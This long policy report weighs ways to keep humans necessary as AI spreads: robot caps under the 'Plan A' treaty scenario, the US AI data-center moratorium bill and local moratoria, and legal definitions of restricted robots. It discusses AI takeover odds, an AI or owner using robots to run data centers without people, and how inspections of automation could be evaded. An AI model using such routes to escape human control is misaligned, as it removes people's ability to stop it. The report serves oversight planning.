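Fourfold growth each year means doubling every six months. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the average doubling time of robot production today at about three years. Humanoid numbers have recently grown about as fast as Plan A would allow, but from a very small base. If the American share of robots is also 35 percent, the world cap in 2032 is about 230 million. Counterpoint expects about 50,000 humanoids to be shipped in 2026. That number would have to quadruple every year until 2032 to reach even 205 million.

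That may be impossible without much better AI. Epoch AI estimates that the supply of high-precision reducers (gearboxes used in robot joints) currently limits humanoid production to roughly 500,000 a year. At fourfold growth, makers would hit this limit in 2028, though Epoch expects suppliers to expand. So the cap might not restrain anyone at first.

The cap might also restrain robot production for only a few years. It would let the number of robots double every six months, while Binder's fully automated economy doubles every 9 to 14 months. Robots can outgrow the rest of the economy for a while because they start as a small part of it. But a US cap that began at 80 million in 2032 and rose fourfold a year would exceed 5 billion in 2035, or about 15 robots for every American. Long before then, firms would probably run short of metal, electricity or useful work for robots to do. A cap meant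 to slow an industrial explosion for a decade would need to allow less growth each year.

During those few years, the cap mainly protects the balance between countries. If both sides expand at the same agreed rate in zones that the other can inspect, neither has to fear that the other will suddenly gain a military lead. Having fewer robots also makes it harder to rebuild chip factories quickly if the agreement collapses.

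Plan A includes a drastic precaution against such a collapse. China would build its new data centers in Canada, and the US would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal failed, each government would expect its rival to seize its data centers abroad and would destroy its own chips first. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. The plan relies on bombing or built-in self-destruct devices to destroy robots, but 80 million machines spread across industrial zones are much harder to destroy than chips in a few large buildings. Anyone who could trigger the self-destruct devices without permission could also wreck a country's industry.

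Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, objects that allowing so much chip production could make a failed agreement more dangerous than no agreement. Without Plan A, a shortage of chips might keep AI research from accelerating suddenly, but if the agreement failed with billions of extra chips already installed, a renewed race would go much faster. The reviewer who questioned the permit price replies that the danger depends more on how well people understand alignment when the race resumes, and that the years of delay should improve that understanding. Davidson's objection is stronger if the countries fail to destroy the chips, and it also applies to robots that survive.

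### Counting robots under a treaty

Chips are unusually easy to count because few factories can make them. Large data centers also use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. In the scenario, companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, inspectors account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's computing power. They cannot trace about 1 percent of sales, and satellite images help them find half of that. Governments offer cash and legal amnesty for the rest. Alexander puts the traceable share at 98.5 percent and says that, by Plan A's calculations, a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the chips it hid.

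Robots don't need special buildings or much power. The best chance of a similar check is probably to count reducers, a type of gearbox, as they leave the factory and compare the total with the number of robots that firms declare. But most other robot components are not scarce, and a secret gearbox factory would probably be much easier to build than a secret fab. Counting reducers would work best early on, before many companies learn to make them.

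The zones would help inspectors enforce the cap. They could register robots at the factory and check them at the gates, and an unregistered robot would be evidence of cheating. But the plan restricts where AI-enabled industry can operate, and robots made in a zone could still be useful outside it. If firms sold them to outside hospitals or construction companies, inspectors would have to track millions of machines that can move on their own.

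A 1 percent error in counting 230 million robots could leave 2.3 million unaccounted for, more than 140 times the number of humanoids installed worldwide in 2025. If Cotra is right that millions of robots and a few thousand people might be enough to maintain a set of data centers and power stations, an error rate that inspectors could tolerate for chips could leave enough robots uncounted to do so in secret.

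Hidden robots would still need materials and somewhere to work. In a discussion that the AI Futures Project started about the plan, one critic argued that a secret effort to build robots, chips and drones would be easy to notice in a world without advanced robotics. But under Plan A there would be hundreds of millions of legal robots, so a secret factory would look much more like the factories around it.

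A treaty could exempt machines that pose little danger. Plan A already includes something similar for consumer chips, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. If production of these chips seemed likely to roughly double, governments could require permits for them, make manufacturers redesign them so they couldn't be used to train AI, or both. For robots, governments would have to agree on which abilities make a machine dangerous, and a software change could alter a robot's abilities overnight.

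### How countries would divide the quota

Plan A gives the US 35 percent of the world's robots and chips, China 20 percent and all other countries 45 percent. At the 2032 cap, China would have about 46 million robots, or one for every 30 people, while the US would have about one for every four. The other countries' share goes mainly to nuclear powers and to countries with data centers or chip industries.

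This division would be hard to justify to China. In 2025, it installed almost 13,000 of the roughly 16,000 new humanoids worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robotics and world models are AI's next frontier*. A quota based on existing robots would give China most of the total, and one based on population would give it about four times as many as the US. Alexander argues that China would sign because it is losing the AI race, so an enforced tie would help it. But China is ahead in robotics, and a cap would limit one of its main advantages.

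The reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, and suggests leaving it out at first and returning to it a year or two later. American politics could add to the delay if Democrats wanted a strict cap to protect jobs and Republicans wanted a loose one to allow growth. The reviewer also thinks major job losses are more likely than not by 2031, a year before the plan's robot boom. Americans might then demand limits before China saw any need for them. A tax on robots would avoid arguing over quotas, but it would leave the number of robots uncertain.

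### The authors' odds and their critics

Five of the six authors estimated a 3 to 15 percent chance that governments will adopt Plan A and a 25 to 50 percent chance that they will choose a nearly unrestrained race, Hamamoto reports. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, has since changed his estimate for Plan A, according to Lawfare. Eli Lifland, another author, thinks people would have a 72 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover under Plan A, compared with 25 percent under the race. These figures are for the whole plan, including its controls on AI research, so they are weak evidence of the value of limiting robots.

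In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that being able to see and count something does not give a government the power to control it. He thinks the plan assumes that an alarmed US president could quickly reorganize the country's AI companies and bind the country for a decade. He also points to China's strong commitment to sovereignty and its right to develop. Both objections apply more strongly to robots, because a cap on them would affect ordinary manufacturers as well as a few AI companies.

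James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, considers 50 percent economic growth in one year close to science fantasy, according to Hamamoto. If he is right, permits would sell for much less and the dividend would shrink, though a cap on robots would also cost the economy less.

One critic in the AI Futures Project discussion wanted stricter limits on hardware and proposed destroying the most advanced chip factories and the machines needed to equip them, arguing that governments control physical objects more competently than ideas. The critic estimated that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, so a broken agreement would not immediately restart a race. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be more powerful if everyone else had given theirs up.

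The authors have since become more interested in measures the US could take alone. In August 2026 they wrote that it might be good to start with domestic regulation and then seek international coordination. Hamamoto lists the four options they offered: a temporary pause in improving leading AI models, minimum shares of computing power for outside customers and safety work, a limit on which models companies may use to automate AI research, and a maximum level of risk that independent assessors would enforce. None of the four would limit robots or data-center construction.

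## The proposed US moratorium on AI data centers

A bill in Congress would stop data-center construction altogether, unlike the domestic measures that Plan A lists. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

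The proposed moratorium would halt construction of AI data centers until Congress passes other laws on AI. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), its sponsors say that slowing AI would "give democracy a chance to catch up".

### Which data centers the bill covers

The bill treats all the buildings and fixed equipment on one site, or on connected sites under common control, as one data center. It would count as an AI data center in either of two cases:

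- The owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale".
- It can draw more than 20 megawatts, and it can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid.

Twenty megawatts would run about 14,000 Nvidia H100s, if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling. Meta used slightly more H100s than that to train Llama 3. The rack test helps separate AI hardware from ordinary servers, because a machine with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so two in one rack would reach the limit.

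The bill does not define "at scale", so a company running models on a few hundred chips could not be sure whether it was covered. A large liquid-cooled supercomputer used to forecast the weather would be covered even if it ran no AI.

### What would have to stop

Under the moratorium, construction and upgrading could not "commence or proceed", so builders would have to stop work on unfinished sites and could not start new ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts of US data-center capacity to come online in 2027, and 22 gigawatts of that is already under construction, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026).

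The bill does not define upgrading. Replacing a broken chip with an identical one is presumably a repair, and installing thousands of newer chips is presumably an upgrade. Owners would have good reason to describe work between these two cases as repairs whenever they could.

The Energy Department would enforce the ban through subpoenas, written questions and inspections. It could also make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines. The department would publish quarterly reports on each data center's finances, water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and jobs. The reports would not have to include how many chips a site has or which models it trains, the facts an inspector worried about dangerous AI would most want.

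The export clause would require the Commerce Department to block sales of computing hardware for AI data centers in any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. The US itself would not have such laws when the ban began, so hardly any other country would qualify, even among close allies. Combined with the ban on new and upgraded American data centers, the clause would nearly freeze the world's supply of AI computing, apart from repairs, small sites and whatever other countries could make for themselves.

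### The conditions for lifting the ban

The moratorium would end once Congress had passed laws that met every condition below and expressly ended it.

| Condition | Main concern |
|---|---|
| Federal approval of AI products before release | Safety, including loss of control; privacy and civil rights |
| Policies to prevent AI from displacing workers | Jobs |
| AI companies' wealth shared with the public | Income |
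| No increase in consumers' utility bills | Household bills |
| No added harm to the climate or environment | Environment |
| Communities able to approve or reject projects | Local control |
| No government subsidies | Public spending |
| Union jobs with strong labor standards | Jobs |

The last five conditions apply only to data centers that companies build or upgrade after the moratorium.

Loss of control comes up only in one phrase of the first condition, which requires that AI products not threaten "the future of humanity". *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) omits that phrase from its summary and refers instead to "long-term economic and social stability". The approval rule applies only when a company releases a product, so a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally.

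The condition on displacement may be the most important for human leverage. Read literally, it would keep AI from replacing workers anywhere in the economy, but Congress might decide that retraining programs satisfy it. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

### What a version aimed at human leverage would need

The bill would stop data-center construction, but it does not address who maintains data centers once they are built. An owner could replace technicians with robots during the moratorium, as long as adding the robots did not count as an upgrade. The bill's definition of a data center covers "stationary items", so robots on wheels might well fall outside it. The union-jobs condition sets no minimum number of workers, so a new site with five union technicians and a thousand robots could probably meet it.

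The moratorium would indirectly preserve some leverage by delaying data centers designed for robots from the start. Today's data centers have aisles and racks that suit human technicians. But the moratorium would also stop the work of construction crews, who do most of the human work that AI's growth now requires. The government would be refusing on everyone's behalf, without giving workers any new power to refuse.

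A law meant to keep people necessary would have to cover existing data centers and include something like the following:

1. A ban on machines that replace parts or restore power and cooling without a person doing some of the physical work.
2. A minimum number of technicians on site, based on computing capacity rather than the amount of repair work. Governments could license them, as they do the operators of nuclear plants.
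3. Protection from dismissal for technicians who refuse work or shut equipment down over a safety concern.
4. Limits on stocks of spare parts and backup fuel, so that an owner could not easily outlast a refusal.
5. Public reports on how many people maintain each site and how many repairs machines carry out.

The limit on backup fuel would be the hardest to defend, because hospitals and banks also rely on data centers that survive power cuts. The staffing requirement would cost much less than a moratorium. Employing three thousand technicians, ten times the usual maximum today, would cost $300 million a year at $100,000 each. That is about 1 percent of the price of a million H100s at $30,000 each. The ban on repair machines would do more to restrain an owner or AI willing to break the law, because it would keep suitable robots out of the building.

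### State and local moratoria

Local governments have acted much faster than Congress. By October 7, 2026, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centers, according to KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). In June, Chang's *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (2026) reported just over 300 such measures since 2023, most of them from 2026.

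Some counts of local restrictions include rules that don't pause or ban data centers. Indiana Public Media's *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers* (2026) cites an Indiana University count of at least 50 counties, but 14 of those only regulate data centers. Many of the pauses last only about six months.

The restrictions are popular with voters. Newsweek's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026) reports that 46 of the 47 local measures decided by November 4 went in favor of tighter controls.

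Statewide limits have been harder to pass. Maine's legislature approved a pause until November 2027 on data centers above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. She objected that it did not exempt a project in Jay that she expected to create 100 permanent jobs and 800 temporary ones, according to Mother Jones' *Why Maine's governor killed a pioneering data center moratorium* (2026). Labor unions have opposed such bills alongside developers, technology companies and electric utilities, the Associated Press reported in *Nation's first state moratorium on data centers vetoed by Maine's governor* (2026). Some union members earn their living building data centers, which is a problem for anyone hoping organized labor will slow AI.

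New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium in July. Her executive order places a one-year pause on state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026). The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June that exempted only public research. BTPM's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026) reports that Hochul's order has wider exemptions and that one assemblyman still hoped to negotiate a version of the bill she would sign.

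These measures have delayed very little so far. SemiAnalysis found that local moratoria and New York's order would probably hold up three projects totaling 2.3 gigawatts, or 6 percent of the capacity due in 2027. Most moratoria only stop officials from accepting new applications, so they do not affect projects that already have permits. Michigan has 45 moratoria, but almost no capacity is planned in the places they cover. Brownsville, Texas, removed the site of a planned SpaceX data center from its city limits, which put it beyond the city's moratorium. The federal bill would avoid these weaknesses because it would apply nationwide and stop work already under way.

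### The Texas pause

Texas had far more data-center construction at stake than New York. By August 2026, companies had asked to connect 474 gigawatts of new demand to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), more than five times the grid's record peak demand. About 90 percent of the requests were for data centers, according to *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility regulator to audit every data center in the queue before approving any more.

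National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the order probably left out about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, including El Paso, and projects that would run entirely on their own power. Exempting private power may make sense for protecting the grid, but it reduces human leverage, because grid workers cannot cut off a data center that has its own power plant.

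The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), advised clients that the order was not a moratorium. In September Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centers. Campaigners soon noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The state's environmental regulator suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system so staff could review each application, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

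Abbott lost reelection on November 3. The environmental regulator resumed its reviews later that month, after a pause of about two months, because Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished gathering information. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that one of the first projects to benefit was a $24 billion SpaceX data center. ERCOT planned to complete the audit by December 10 and discuss it with utility regulators a week later. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium when she takes office in January, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

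### Whether to target data centers or superintelligence

ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, opposes a US ban on data centers. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that companies limited to their existing data centers would spend more on improving algorithms. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model equal to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has fallen from around $43,000 to $73. That is a fall of about 60 percent a year since GPT-2 appeared in 2019. The figure overstates what a company could achieve under the moratorium, because some of the fall comes from faster and cheaper chips. But it still suggests that AI could improve a great deal without more data centers.

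Leahy and Alfour also call a domestic ban "unilateral disarmament", because China could keep building. They prefer international agreements that take effect only after enough countries join. They also suggest export controls on countries that build data centers above a certain size, and sanctions or tariffs on countries that automate too much of their economies. They therefore disagree with Sanders mainly over whether the US should act before other countries do.

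The export ban is partly meant to answer the objection that a moratorium would push data-center construction abroad. A US company could not easily move to the United Arab Emirates if American suppliers were unable to equip its new data center. But China could still use its own chips. Many American-designed chips are also made in Taiwan, so the ban's effect would depend largely on whether the Commerce Department could control hardware that never entered the US.

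### Relocation, cost and policing

Developers can move between states more easily than between countries. Sid Jha, who runs the climate-risk company Arbol, predicts in Higgins' *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions* that developers will go where rules are looser. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors faster development, warns in the same article that investment could move overseas. A federal ban would address Jha's concern but make Castro's more pressing.

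Good estimates of lost investment are scarce. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the projects that New York stopped at $10 billion, but a one-year pause may only postpone that spending or send it to another state. The SpaceX project in Texas alone is worth more than twice that amount.

Supporters could argue that construction is easier to police than software, because a large data center needs land, building crews and a lot of electricity, while a company can improve an algorithm without anyone outside noticing. Experience in Texas suggests that officials also need something they can withhold from companies that don't cooperate. Only 28 of 377 data-center companies replied when the utility regulator surveyed them about water and power, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. After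 Abbott made grid connections depend on cooperation, ERCOT got answers from 95 percent of the projects in its audit. Only six of more than 400 had agreed by early December to make their answers public.

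## How a law could define restricted robots and automated facilities

A law meant to keep people necessary would have to specify which machines and buildings it covers, and electricity use alone is a poor guide. A small plant where robots build more robots could do more to end human leverage than a large data center where technicians make every repair. Besides size, lawmakers could base the definitions on what a robot can do, how much supervision it needs, or how long a site could run without people.

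### RAND's proposal

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025), by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues at RAND, is one of the few detailed discussions of such rules. They worry mainly that a hostile government, a criminal or an AI could hijack other people's robots. In their most detailed scenario, robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads that emergency services need. They add that people who could repair the damage might be scarce if robots had taken over their jobs, which is the closest they come to the argument for human leverage.

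The proposed remedies form a pyramid with three layers. The bottom layer is safe design. For example, a robot that malfunctions should move out of the way and wait for someone to collect it, and people should monitor the crucial steps of any hazardous operation. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer is laws, which range from making manufacturers liable for harm to banning certain robots.

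Vermeer and colleagues are most concerned about robots that combine high mobility, dexterous manipulation and an onboard computer powerful enough to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Such a robot could do most of what a human intruder could, even if someone cut its outside connection. Vermeer and colleagues suggest banning these robots from some sensitive places or regulating them carefully. They would ban armed versions throughout civilian life.

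In another of their examples, governments could ban fully autonomous businesses that manufacture, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, if the benefits did not justify the extreme risk. A chemical company might escape this ban by hiring one driver to make the deliveries, because the ban would apply only where machines do everything. A stricter version would require a person at each stage who understands the process and can halt it.

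Vermeer and colleagues also borrow the principle of least functionality from cybersecurity. A robot would have only the hardware and software its job requires, and anyone who wanted to add more would have to justify the addition. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. But the principle conflicts with the main attraction of general-purpose robots, which is that buyers don't have to decide in advance what to use them for. It also favors specialized machines, which could replace data-center technicians as thoroughly as humanoids.

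The RAND team doubts that broad bans would work. Governments and companies would first have to agree that the danger outweighs the economic value, which might not be true in most cases. Inspectors would struggle to check so many robots. Some makers would deliberately break the rules, and honest ones might design products that complied with a ban but defeated its purpose. The team therefore prefers to restrict robots by location. For instance, a cleaning robot would be legal in most homes and offices but not in the Oval Office. Supporters of human leverage could apply the same method to data centers, power stations and fabs.

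### Combinations of abilities

The physicist Anthony Aguirre draws a similar line for software in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He describes AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. An auction-bidding program is autonomous without being general or especially intelligent, while AlphaGo is highly intelligent but can only play the board game Go. He would allow AI with one or two of these properties, though in the chapter *Engineering the future* he warns that systems with two would take major efforts to manage. Developers who combined all three would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence.

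A robot law could copy this structure by requiring a permit for robots with all three of RAND's features and imposing strict liability for those with two. This would exempt most existing machines, since an ordinary factory arm is bolted to the floor and does a few fixed tasks.

Lawmakers would still have to set a threshold for each feature. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, originally needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second to produce text as fast as a person thinks. A later model of similar quality needed as few as 3 × 10¹⁴. A limit on onboard computing based on the older figure would have allowed computers ten times as powerful as the later model required. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually it would affect ordinary equipment.

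A law could not rely on the word AGI, because companies define it to suit themselves. Aguirre cites leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly defined it as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have published several scales of autonomy, and the best known is for driving. The table compares the levels in SAE International's *SAE J3016* (2026) with those that Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues adapted for data-center repair at Microsoft Research in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (2024).

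| Level | Driving | Data-center repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Skilled technicians do every task by hand |
| 1 | Support for steering or speed, with constant supervision by the driver | Technicians operate devices that help them |
| 2 | Support for steering and speed, with constant supervision by the driver | Machines do specialized tasks under supervision or by remote control |
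| 3 | Automated driving under defined conditions, but a person must drive after an alert or an evident malfunction | Machines do whole tasks from end to end with limited supervision |
| 4 | Automated driving under defined conditions, with no need for a person to drive to reduce risk | Machines do every repair without supervision |
| 5 | Automated driving in all conditions in which people can drive | (no such level) |

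The driving entries are SAE International's short descriptions, which it distinguishes from its full definitions. SAE created the scale to describe cars rather than to restrict them. An early summary, *Automated driving*, presents the levels as "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal." The 2026 edition is expressly not a safety standard. A level applies to the driving feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels during a single trip. The level also depends on the role the designers gave the person, not on what that person actually does, so a driver who stops watching the road still counts as the driver.

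Hong and colleagues described the levels data centers would pass through on the way to repairing themselves. In 2024 they were developing robots between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 4, people could oversee a site without entering its halls, and builders could pack equipment more densely because nobody would need to reach it.

Other scales use the same numbers for different things. In Dell's *Autonomous operations*, a Level 5 system handles all IT management operations without exception. A data center could reach Dell's Level 5 while technicians replaced every broken part by hand, which is Level 0 on the Microsoft scale. For industrial plants, the equipment maker Yokogawa uses broader stages, from semi-autonomous to autonomous operations. At the semi-autonomous stage, people coordinate the machines, and operators remain responsible for safety.

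Chinese organizations have published several scales for grading humanoid robots. The China Institute of Electronics released one in May 2025, according to China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025). It has five levels of rising intelligence, L1 to L5, and 22 main indicators in four areas: perception and cognition, decision-making and learning, physical execution, and collaboration. It is meant to help companies design robots, compare them and declare what they can do. Tongji University's *How Pudong Can Further Strengthen the Standardized Layout of Humanoid Robots* describes two more grading guides, issued by Shanghai's Pudong district. A restrictive law could borrow these tests, but companies that now want the highest grade would then want the lowest, and could program their robots to do badly.

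China is writing levels of driving automation into binding law. From July 2027, Level 3 and Level 4 systems must drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive person, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. Officials will assess the manufacturer, review its safety evidence and test the vehicle. This law lets a machine replace the driver once it drives safely enough. A law to protect human leverage would have to restrict machines even when they work well, and would treat better test results as a reason to restrict them.

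Vehicles with a high level of automation can still rely on human workers. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published guidance on training the remote assistants who support Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles (AVSC, 2026). A strike by these assistants might strand many driverless vehicles.

### Size

Size is the easiest criterion to write into a law. One threshold in the moratorium bill is 20 megawatts, and Plan A uses a count of robots. Inspectors can read an electricity meter, and China is making humanoids easier to count. A platform that opened in June 2026 can give each humanoid a unique identity that it keeps from development through sale and repair to recycling, according to the Beijing government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026).

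The size of a site and the number of robots in it are poor guides to whether it needs people. Ten robots that could repair a power station would matter more than a thousand robot vacuum cleaners.

### Dependence on people

Lawmakers could instead regulate dependence itself. They could measure it in at least three ways:

- **Running time:** how long a site could keep up its output with nobody there and nobody operating it remotely.
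- **Repairs:** the share that people carry out.
- **Reproduction:** whether a site could build more of the machines it runs on.

A site that could do all of these things without people would be well on the way to self-sufficiency. But the measures can give conflicting results, and a small share of repairs can matter a great deal. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes how to maintain a one-megawatt data center in space, where calling a technician is extremely expensive. Automatic systems would handle frequent, predictable tasks, and robots would do standard mechanical work. Groups of specialized robots or astronauts on short visits would deal with stuck connectors, bent latches and leaks of unknown origin. These might be a tiny share of all repairs, but a leak that nobody could fix might shut down much of the site.

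### Four test cases

Four imaginary sites show how much the choice of rule matters.

1. A phone plant draws 10 megawatts and uses fixed robot arms. Nobody works there at night, and a crew repairs the machines during the day.
2. A warehouse has 2,000 humanoids that operators abroad control movement by movement. The robots' own computers do little more than keep them balanced, and local technicians repair them.
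3. A data center draws 100 megawatts. It has no robots, and technicians come when its software reports a fault.
4. A robot plant uses 500 humanoids to assemble more of the same model from bought parts. They have all three of RAND's features and repair one another, while one person watches on a screen.

Suppose the ability rule covers any robot with RAND's three features. The level rule covers sites where machines complete whole production or repair tasks with limited supervision (Level 3 on the Microsoft scale). The size rule covers sites above 20 megawatts or 1,000 mobile robots. The dependence rule covers any site that could keep 90 percent of its output for 30 days without people, relies on people for less than half of its repairs, or assembles the kind of robot it uses.

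| Site | Ability rule | Level rule | Size rule | Dependence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone plant | No | Yes, at night | No | No |
| Humanoid warehouse | No | No | Yes | No |
| Data center | No | No | Yes | Yes, for running time |
| Robot plant | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The phone plant is a lights-out factory, but its day crew could stop it fairly soon by staying home. The level rule would still restrict it, because the rule is based on who is present while the machines run, regardless of who keeps them working. If the rule were based only on who does the repairs, the plant would be exempt.

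With one operator per robot around the clock, the warehouse would employ about 8,400 people working 40 hours a week. Their leverage might be of little use to the country where the warehouse stands, because its government could not protect them from being fired and a foreign government could order them to stop working. Their recorded movements could also train software to replace them. The dependence rule would exempt the site until that happened, while the size rule would cover it regardless of how much labor it uses.

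Data centers are the most important sites for stopping AI, but neither the ability rule nor the level rule would cover them. A dependence rule based only on repairs would also exclude them, because people do all of their repairs. Yet even at the highest failure rate IBM reported, a data center with working power and cooling would lose only about 5 percent of its hardware in 30 days without repairs.

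The size rule would exempt the robot plant at the stage when regulators could most easily control it. If the plant kept the robots it made and grew at the fourfold yearly rate that Plan A allows, it would go from 500 robots to 1,000 in six months and about half a million in five years. The owner could stay below the threshold indefinitely by selling most of the robots.

### How owners could evade the ability rule

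An owner could avoid the ability rule by keeping the powerful computer in a data center and having it control the robot by radio. Vermeer and colleagues' sample policies would allow robots to receive wireless signals only from authorized controllers, and software updates only through a cable at an approved charging station. But another of their sample policies would require an encrypted wireless channel for human controllers. Legal robots would therefore have radios too, and an inspector would have to establish whether a person or an AI was sending the commands.

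Owners could also divide the work among simpler machines. Hong and colleagues expect many small robots, rather than a few humanoids, to maintain data-center networks. One of their prototypes is an arm that reaches between cables to unplug a transceiver, the part that connects a fiber-optic cable to a machine. Another cleans and inspects the transceiver and cable. It can inspect an eight-fiber cable in under 30 seconds, faster than a trained person, and it signals for human help when it can't confirm that the parts are clean. Neither machine needs legs or general AI, so inspectors who tested robots one at a time would probably approve both.

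Aguirre recommends building AI in much the same way, from limited parts that are general and highly capable only in combination, because he thinks people could control such systems. But the combination threatens human leverage, so inspectors would have to test all the machines in a building together. They could deliberately cause common faults, such as a dirty cable or a dead server, and record which ones the machines can fix without help.

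### How owners could evade the level rule

China's car industry shows how companies could evade rules based on levels of automation. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that carmakers advertised "L2.9" driving and, after crashes, often argued that the system was merely an assistant and the driver should have paid attention. Some cars checked attention by detecting small pulls on the steering wheel, which reckless drivers imitated by hanging objects on it. The new standards make carmakers partly liable at Levels 3 and 4 and require safety checks, including road tests, before a company changes the software that controls automated driving.

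A factory owner could use a similar trick by naming one employee as the supervisor of 10,000 machines and registering the plant at Level 2. To detect this, inspectors could check how many machines each supervisor watches and how often the supervisor changes what the machines do.

Remote control makes automation levels even easier to manipulate. Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems with more clarity* (2021) explains that SAE does not count a vehicle as automated while a distant person drives it. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) gives the example of a driverless vehicle that needs help with a passing maneuver. The vehicle is Level 3 if a remote person drives it through the maneuver, but Level 4 if that person only sends instructions and the vehicle drives itself.

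The owner of the humanoid warehouse could make the same change with a software update. Operators who had guided every movement would start sending general instructions, so each could run dozens of robots. Inspectors could detect this by counting the commands per robot, or by cutting the connection without warning and timing how long the robots kept working. A law could follow China's example for cars and require a new inspection before each major update.

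### How owners could evade the size rule

Owners could divide a large site into several small ones. The moratorium bill partly prevents this by treating connected sites under common control as one, but separate companies could still own neighboring buildings. A limit on the number of robots would encourage manufacturers to make each one do more. For example, a machine with eight arms would count as one robot but might replace several workers.

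Inspectors could adjust for this by estimating how many hours of human work each model replaces in a week. They would have to revise the estimate whenever the software improved, which would make the size rule much less simple.

### How owners could evade the dependence rule

To measure running time, an inspector could send everyone home, disconnect any remote operators and record the site's output. A few days might be enough for the phone plant. A data center would show almost no change, because even at IBM's highest failure rate it would lose less than half of 1 percent of its hardware in three days. At the failure rates IBM and Meta reported, losing a tenth of its hardware would take between two months and three and a half years. The inspector would have to estimate the running time there from the owner's repair records instead.

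An owner could also make a site look dependent on people by programming it to stop each night until someone pressed a button. Anyone who controlled the software could remove that requirement in minutes. Inspectors should therefore count only human work that the machines on site physically cannot do.

The share of repairs done by people is just as easy to manipulate, and it can change for unrelated reasons. Suppose robots reseated every faulty network card and technicians handled the faults that reseating didn't fix. At the reseating success rates in *From ASIC to Fleet*, people would do 37 percent of the repairs on the operator's own card and 61 percent on a supplier's, with identical robots. If a law required people to do at least half of all repairs, the site would be legal only if it used the supplier's card. It would be better to list the types of fault that only people can fix and check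 whether the list is getting shorter.

Reproduction is hard to define because no factory makes everything it needs. If the rule covered only plants that made every part of their robots, it would probably cover none until it was too late. If it covered any plant where robots help assemble robots, it could apply to ordinary manufacturers that pose little danger. An owner could also try to avoid the rule by putting assembly in one company and parts in another, so that neither could reproduce its machines alone.

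Inspectors could instead measure the hours of human work in each new robot, including work at suppliers. Unless its maker sells at a loss, a $30,000 robot cannot contain more than 1,000 hours of labor at $30 an hour, because wages would then exceed the price. If the hours per robot fell from 1,000 to 100, the same workforce could produce ten times as many robots, and each worker's refusal would matter less to the total. Payroll and purchase records would supply most of the data for domestic companies, but foreign suppliers might refuse to share theirs.

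A data center's owner could satisfy all of these measures and still keep enough capable humanoid robots in a nearby warehouse to replace every technician. The law would therefore need to pair the dependence rule with an ability rule that covers robots kept off the site as well as on it, and inspectors would have to search the warehouse too.

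## Dockworkers' contracts and automation in ports

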